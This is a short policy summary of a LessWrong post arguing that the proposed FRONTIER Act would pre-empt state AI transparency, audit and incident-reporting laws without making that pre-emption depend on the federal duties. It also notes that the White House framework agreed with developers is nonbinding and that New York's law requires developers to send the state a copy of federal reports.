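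A bill called the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including the laws in California, New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill doesn't make the override depend on the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency requirements, the state laws could stay blocked with nothing in their place. The post says one added sentence would fix this.

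The safety framework that the White House agreed with leading developers in the autumn could not fill such a gap, because it is nonbinding. Federal reporting would otherwise have advantages, because one agency could compare incidents across all developers and each company would have a single deadline. States could still keep some oversight. New York's law, for example, requires a developer that reports under an approved federal rule to send the state a copy at the same time.
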